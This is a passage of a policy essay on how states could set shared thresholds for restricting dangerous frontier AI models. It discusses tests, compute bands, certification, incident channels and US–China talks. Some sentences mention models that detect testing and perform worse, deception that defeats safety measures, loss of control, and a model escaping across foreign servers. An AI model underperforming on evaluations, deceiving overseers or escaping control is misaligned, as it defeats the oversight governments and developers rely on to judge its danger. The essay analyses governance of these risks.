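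The dollar figures are rough, and they leave out the attacks that AI helps defenders stop. Anterola and colleagues reply that the total would still be about $18 billion even if defenders stopped all the additional common crime. They also point out that the test does not depend on these figures, since it marks when models first carried out a complete attack. But this means no one has weighed the harm against what the world would lose by restricting such models. The method counts harm everywhere but leaves out C, the cost of a false positive, so it cannot identify the globally optimal threshold.

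The rule also lets one lucky attempt decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval it uses, this happens whenever the model succeeds even once. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would therefore cross the threshold about 10% of the time in a test with 10 attempts, and 63% of the time in a test with 100. A larger token budget also raises the success rate. A government that wanted a lax threshold could accept the rule in public and then argue for fewer attempts and a smaller budget.

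Outside experts could run this test now, but no official body can make developers take it or act on the result. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's code of practice, or a successor to SB 53, could be used for enforcement.

Thresholds for other dangers are less developed. For biological weapons, the researchers found no test that covers a whole attack, has been independently confirmed and leaves room for scores to rise. For models that automate AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. A regulator could confirm that a model had crossed it only after those three months. States that adopted the method today would have a common threshold for hacking but not for biological weapons, which could kill the most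 people.

### A band of training computation

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes a number that is easier to check. It would apply extra safety measures to models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that supports the proposal, adds that the models should also have capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The group launched its report, *The Essential Convergence*, in Geneva on 6 July, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026).

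The threshold would serve only to prevent four dangers: attacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that people cannot control. Governments would review the threshold number as training methods improve.

The group argues that states are already moving towards this figure. South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, identifies the most powerful systems by their computation, capability and effect on society, with about 10^26 operations as a reference point. In China, according to GCSP, a framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a special tier for advanced systems near the same figure. That framework guides companies but is not a statute. The draft American bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a similar figure.

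The convergence is weaker than this list suggests. The EU's figure is a tenth of the band's lower limit, and the American executive order of June 2026 designates models by their hacking ability alone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and deliberately sets no computing threshold. The paper does not represent the Chinese government's position, but it is a reason to doubt that Chinese experts consider 10^26 settled.

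Computation is a useful measure because developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, and because a very large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. But the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 10^25 in two years, and models with that capability will fall below the band.

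A computing threshold also affects countries unequally. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the band's lower limit of 10^26. A country short of chips has reason to favour a threshold that its own developers rarely reach. Because the band extends to 10^27, a host country could choose that upper limit and an importing country the lower one, and both could claim to comply.

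### Why a shared number can be wrong

Countries can agree on a threshold that is not the best one for the world. In the worked example, the host wants a threshold of 7.5%, the importing country wants 0.2%, and 1% would be best for the world. Neither country would propose 1% if it considered only its own interests. If each has a veto, the host can refuse anything much stricter than 7.5% unless it gets something in return, such as matching restrictions by its rivals.

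Suppose the two countries compromise on a threshold halfway between their preferred ones, at about 3.8%. This is almost four times the global optimum, but if models are spread evenly across the range of p, it removes about four-fifths of the avoidable loss that the host's own threshold would cause. Most of that loss comes from leaving the most dangerous undesignated models unrestricted, and lowering the threshold restricts those first.

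A single threshold also works poorly when some models could do more harm than others, much as the flat 30% sulphur cut ignored where the sulphur landed. If publishing a model's weights triples the harm it could do, the global threshold is about 0.3% for publishing it and 1% for keeping it on the developer's servers. Unlike a computing threshold, the method of Anterola and colleagues can account for this difference because it adjusts for exposure.

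A shared threshold could even weaken existing protection. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 operations for uniformity, its current duties would no longer apply to a model trained with half that amount. An agreement that sets only a minimum standard avoids this, because each state can still be stricter.

### Certified countries and trade bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries instead of companies. Each country's own regulator would license and inspect developers, and the organisation would check that the country's oversight met agreed minimum standards. To discourage countries from refusing to take part, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to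 them.

The bans resemble the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members. Trager and colleagues add a rule that a country must enforce the bans to keep its own certificate, which could make the bans more reliable. Normally each government hopes others will bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this rule a government that declined to punish would put its own trade at risk.

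Similar systems already exist for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls are inadequate. Banks elsewhere then become more cautious about dealing with those countries.

In the worked example, such a penalty could lower a host's threshold to the global one even if the host gave no weight to foreigners. Restricting a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous gives that host a net loss of about 0.69C. If it would lose that much in trade by leaving such models unrestricted, its threshold would fall from 7.5% to 1%. Leakage would also fall, because suppliers in other certified countries would follow the same rules.

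No government has set up such an organisation. Trager and colleagues hoped states could agree on its structure within six months of a summit. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

The threat of a ban may also not be credible, because the countries that would have to impose it depend on American models and chips. So many companies now use AI to write software and design products that a ban on goods made with uncertified AI could amount to a ban on most trade with the United States. Few governments would accept that loss of trade over a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model a company had used to make a product.

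A ban limited to the models themselves would be easier to enforce, and the EU already sets conditions for selling models to Europeans. Importing countries also have some power over hardware, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips with machines from a single Dutch company. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so it is unlikely to threaten the United States over AI safety.

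### Compensation and rewards

A compensation fund would change who pays for harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks for principles in how nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage are handled. Nuclear treaties, for instance, make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, usually up to a limit, and require the operator to carry insurance. With an international fund for AI, a victim in Kenya could claim compensation without suing a developer in California.

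A fund changes a threshold only if contributions rise with the danger. If the host's contributions covered half of the harm abroad, in addition to the 10% of worldwide harm that its own residents suffer, its threshold would fall from 7.5% to about 1.4%. If the host paid the same fee whatever its developers released, victims would receive money but the threshold would stay at 7.5%. Tran proposes no particular institution, because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely. Tran also asks why taxpayers should insure private companies' risks.

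States could also reward other states that accept limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. The organisation they propose could monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do so, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology.

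Early access to models that find software flaws would be an attractive reward because a country's banks and hospitals could repair their systems before attackers could use the same models. But free alternatives make any offer of access less valuable, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Rewards for importing countries would also leave the host's own threshold unchanged. Their main effect could be to reduce leakage, by giving other countries a reason to regulate data centres on their territory.

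### When to warn other states

Most proposals for sharing information start with serious incidents. Under the proposal in GCSP's article, companies would report these incidents within about 72 hours: theft of a model's weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards, deception that defeats safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. New York's RAISE Act has a similar deadline.

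This list covers what a company should report, but not when one government should warn another. "Behaviour outside intended limits" could include thousands of trivial errors. The rules for epidemics show how governments might decide which incidents to report. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government asks whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. A similar test would probably have required a warning about the break-in at Hugging Face, since it was unusual and its target had staff and users in many countries.

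The duty of notification in the 2001 articles on transboundary harm applies earlier, before a state authorises a risky activity. For AI, a government could combine the two duties by telling a common body about the general danger before a release and quickly warning any states that an incident reached.

Warnings would reduce the harm from a false negative, because people abroad could disconnect or repair their systems in time. If warnings prevented a third of that harm, the globally optimal threshold would rise from 1% to about 1.5%, so the world could leave slightly more models unrestricted. Warnings would not by themselves make a host care more about foreigners.

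A reporting duty works only if someone notices the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its test break-ins, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only then. Governments may also hesitate to report. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from the region. A government that reported an incident involving a domestic model might expect other countries to ban the model.

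Few countries are ready to exchange such warnings. The World Internet Conference examined arrangements in 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses, and sharing risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China discussed AI several times in the autumn of 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

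After the visit, both governments published short, almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The statements establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the channel, and gives November as the date of the next round.

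Neither text contains a threshold. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page with little detail. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

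Officials have described much more than the governments have put in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials had not publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

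Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The evidence for this is Bessent's spoken account, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

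| Subject | What the governments wrote | What officials or news reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in November | The talks should cover the safety of advanced AI |
| Incident channel | Both sides will establish one | Each side should send prompt warnings about its own models |
| Guardrails | No published list | The leaders agreed on a minimum |
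| Military decisions | Nothing in the September passages on AI | In November, Bessent said humans should always take part |
| Terrorists | Nothing in the September passages on AI | In May, Bessent promised a protocol to keep advanced models away from them |

The governments' text would change only the information they share. That could still have some effect on thresholds, because part of a government's fear of losing a race comes from not knowing what its rival is doing. In the worked example, this fear raised the host's threshold from 7.5% to 12.1%. If the talks halved the fear, the threshold would fall to about 9.8%.

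A channel can also fail during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

### Rivals that do not trust inspections

Agreements on thresholds are hard to verify because a state can cheat on a test without inspectors noticing. It could submit a weaker version of a model or keep the dangerous one inside a laboratory. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may then perform worse. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for one low biology score. Auditors who also check whether safeguards work would need confidential data on identity checks, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and protection against theft.

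The certification plan leaves laboratory inspections to each country's own regulator instead of international inspectors. This protects trade secrets and makes it harder for a rival to spy. But a rival that distrusts a country's government will distrust its regulator too. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a dangerous project to its defence ministry.

Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of specialised chips, each with its own identity number. The register would show where a very large training run was possible, and states could check it without seeing a model. It would support a computing threshold better than a capability threshold. Rival states may therefore adopt a computing threshold, which is cruder but requires less trust.

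Some arrangements need hardly any verification. The United States gains from warning China about a stolen model that could help terrorists, whether or not China would do the same. A rule that neither side publishes the weights of models above a certain capability level would also be fairly easy to monitor, because anyone can see when weights are published.

### Open-weight models

Such a rule would be hard to negotiate. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and China gains customers and influence abroad from them. American developers keep most of their leading models private. China would therefore lose more than the United States from a ban on publishing dangerous weights, and would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

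Without a limit on open models, the other arrangements would lose much of their benefit. If open models reach the level of restricted ones after a few months, restricting the closed models mostly delays the harm. The delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to repair software or improve screening for biological weapons. A threshold for open weights also has to apply before publication, since no one can recall the weights afterwards.

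In a report, the World Internet Conference lists open models among five priorities for international coordination and calls for better ways to detect risks, match the response to their severity and trace responsibility. Chinese companies contributed to the report, including Alibaba, which publishes open models. Their participation suggests that the subject is open for discussion in China, though not that the companies would accept a ban.

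### States with no frontier developer

Most countries have no developer of leading models, yet in the worked example they could bear much of the harm. Trager and colleagues would give such countries seats on the organisation's board and let them take part at low cost. Without that help, a poor country with no AI regulator might fail the certification review for lack of staff and lose access to chips, even though it had endangered no one.

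These countries can easily promise not to build dangerous models, because they were not going to build any. They need a promise from the host, but they have little to offer in exchange unless they negotiate together. A large group of importing countries could demand early warnings or compensation as a condition of market access, as the EU can on its own. The group would have to keep negotiating together even when a host offered some members better terms.

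An equal-treatment rule like the Nordic one would require the host's regulator to count importing countries' losses even if none of those countries attended a meeting. This would help them without giving them a vote, but hosts have little reason to accept it.

### Waiting for a crisis

Many agreements on dangerous technology followed a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, with a memorandum that specified the cables and equipment. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents.

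The events of 2026 fit this pattern in a small way. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. The break-in may have helped bring about the agreement, but the governments were already interested, since Bessent had spoken of a joint protocol in May.

Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan, even if disasters produce agreements. A crisis raises governments' estimates of p and H, but it does not necessarily make them care more about foreigners. A disaster that mostly killed people in poor countries might change little in Washington or Beijing. Governments under pressure also tend to protect their own residents first. When American officials became alarmed about Fable 5, they cut off every foreign user within three days of its release.

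The Chernobyl convention was agreed quickly partly because it requires only notification and does not set safety standards for reactors. An AI disaster might produce a duty to warn within months, while a common threshold might take years. Governments could adopt a threshold much faster if they had already agreed on a test, so the technical work is worth doing before governments are ready to sign an agreement.

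### Two states or all of them

The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so an agreement between them could remove most leakage without anyone else's consent. It would also count more of the harm than either country does alone. Suppose that, for a model built in the host country, the rival would bear 10% of the cost of a mistaken restriction and 20% of the harm from a dangerous model. Their joint threshold would then be about 2.9%:

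| Arrangement | Harm counted | Leakage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host acts alone | 10% | 50% | about 13.9% |
| Both states restrict, but each counts only its own losses | 10% | 0 | about 7.5% |
| Both states also count each other's losses | 30% | 0 | about 2.9% |
| The same, with some leakage through other countries | 30% | 10% | about 3.3% |
| Universal agreement that counts everyone equally | 100% | 0 | 1% |

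*Illustrative thresholds for a model built in the host country, with C = 1 and H = 99.*

On these numbers, a sincere agreement between two states achieves most of what a universal one could, but it is difficult to get each state to count the other's losses. Rivals do not usually do that out of goodwill, though a government may protect its rival's residents if it expects the same in return, or if a disaster there would also hurt its own people. If the two states only matched restrictions, without counting each other's losses, the host would remain at its selfish threshold of 7.5%.

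A universal agreement could also be worse than a bilateral one. If almost 200 governments had to consent, they might settle on a threshold lax enough for every host to accept. A universal treaty with a 7.5% threshold would protect people in Kenya less than an agreement between the United States and China with a 2.9% threshold, even though Kenya would have helped negotiate the treaty and not the bilateral agreement.

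But the two leading states could agree on terms that suit only themselves. They might restrict models that threaten both of them and ignore dangers specific to other countries, such as fraud in a language few Americans or Chinese speak. They might also keep the best hacking models for their own intelligence agencies. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. That approach would work better if the founders published the threshold and the test from the start, so that other governments could see which dangers the founders had left out.

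The incident channel shows the limits of a bilateral arrangement. If an American model escaped and spread through servers in Brazil, the United States could use the channel to tell China, but neither government has promised to tell Brazil.
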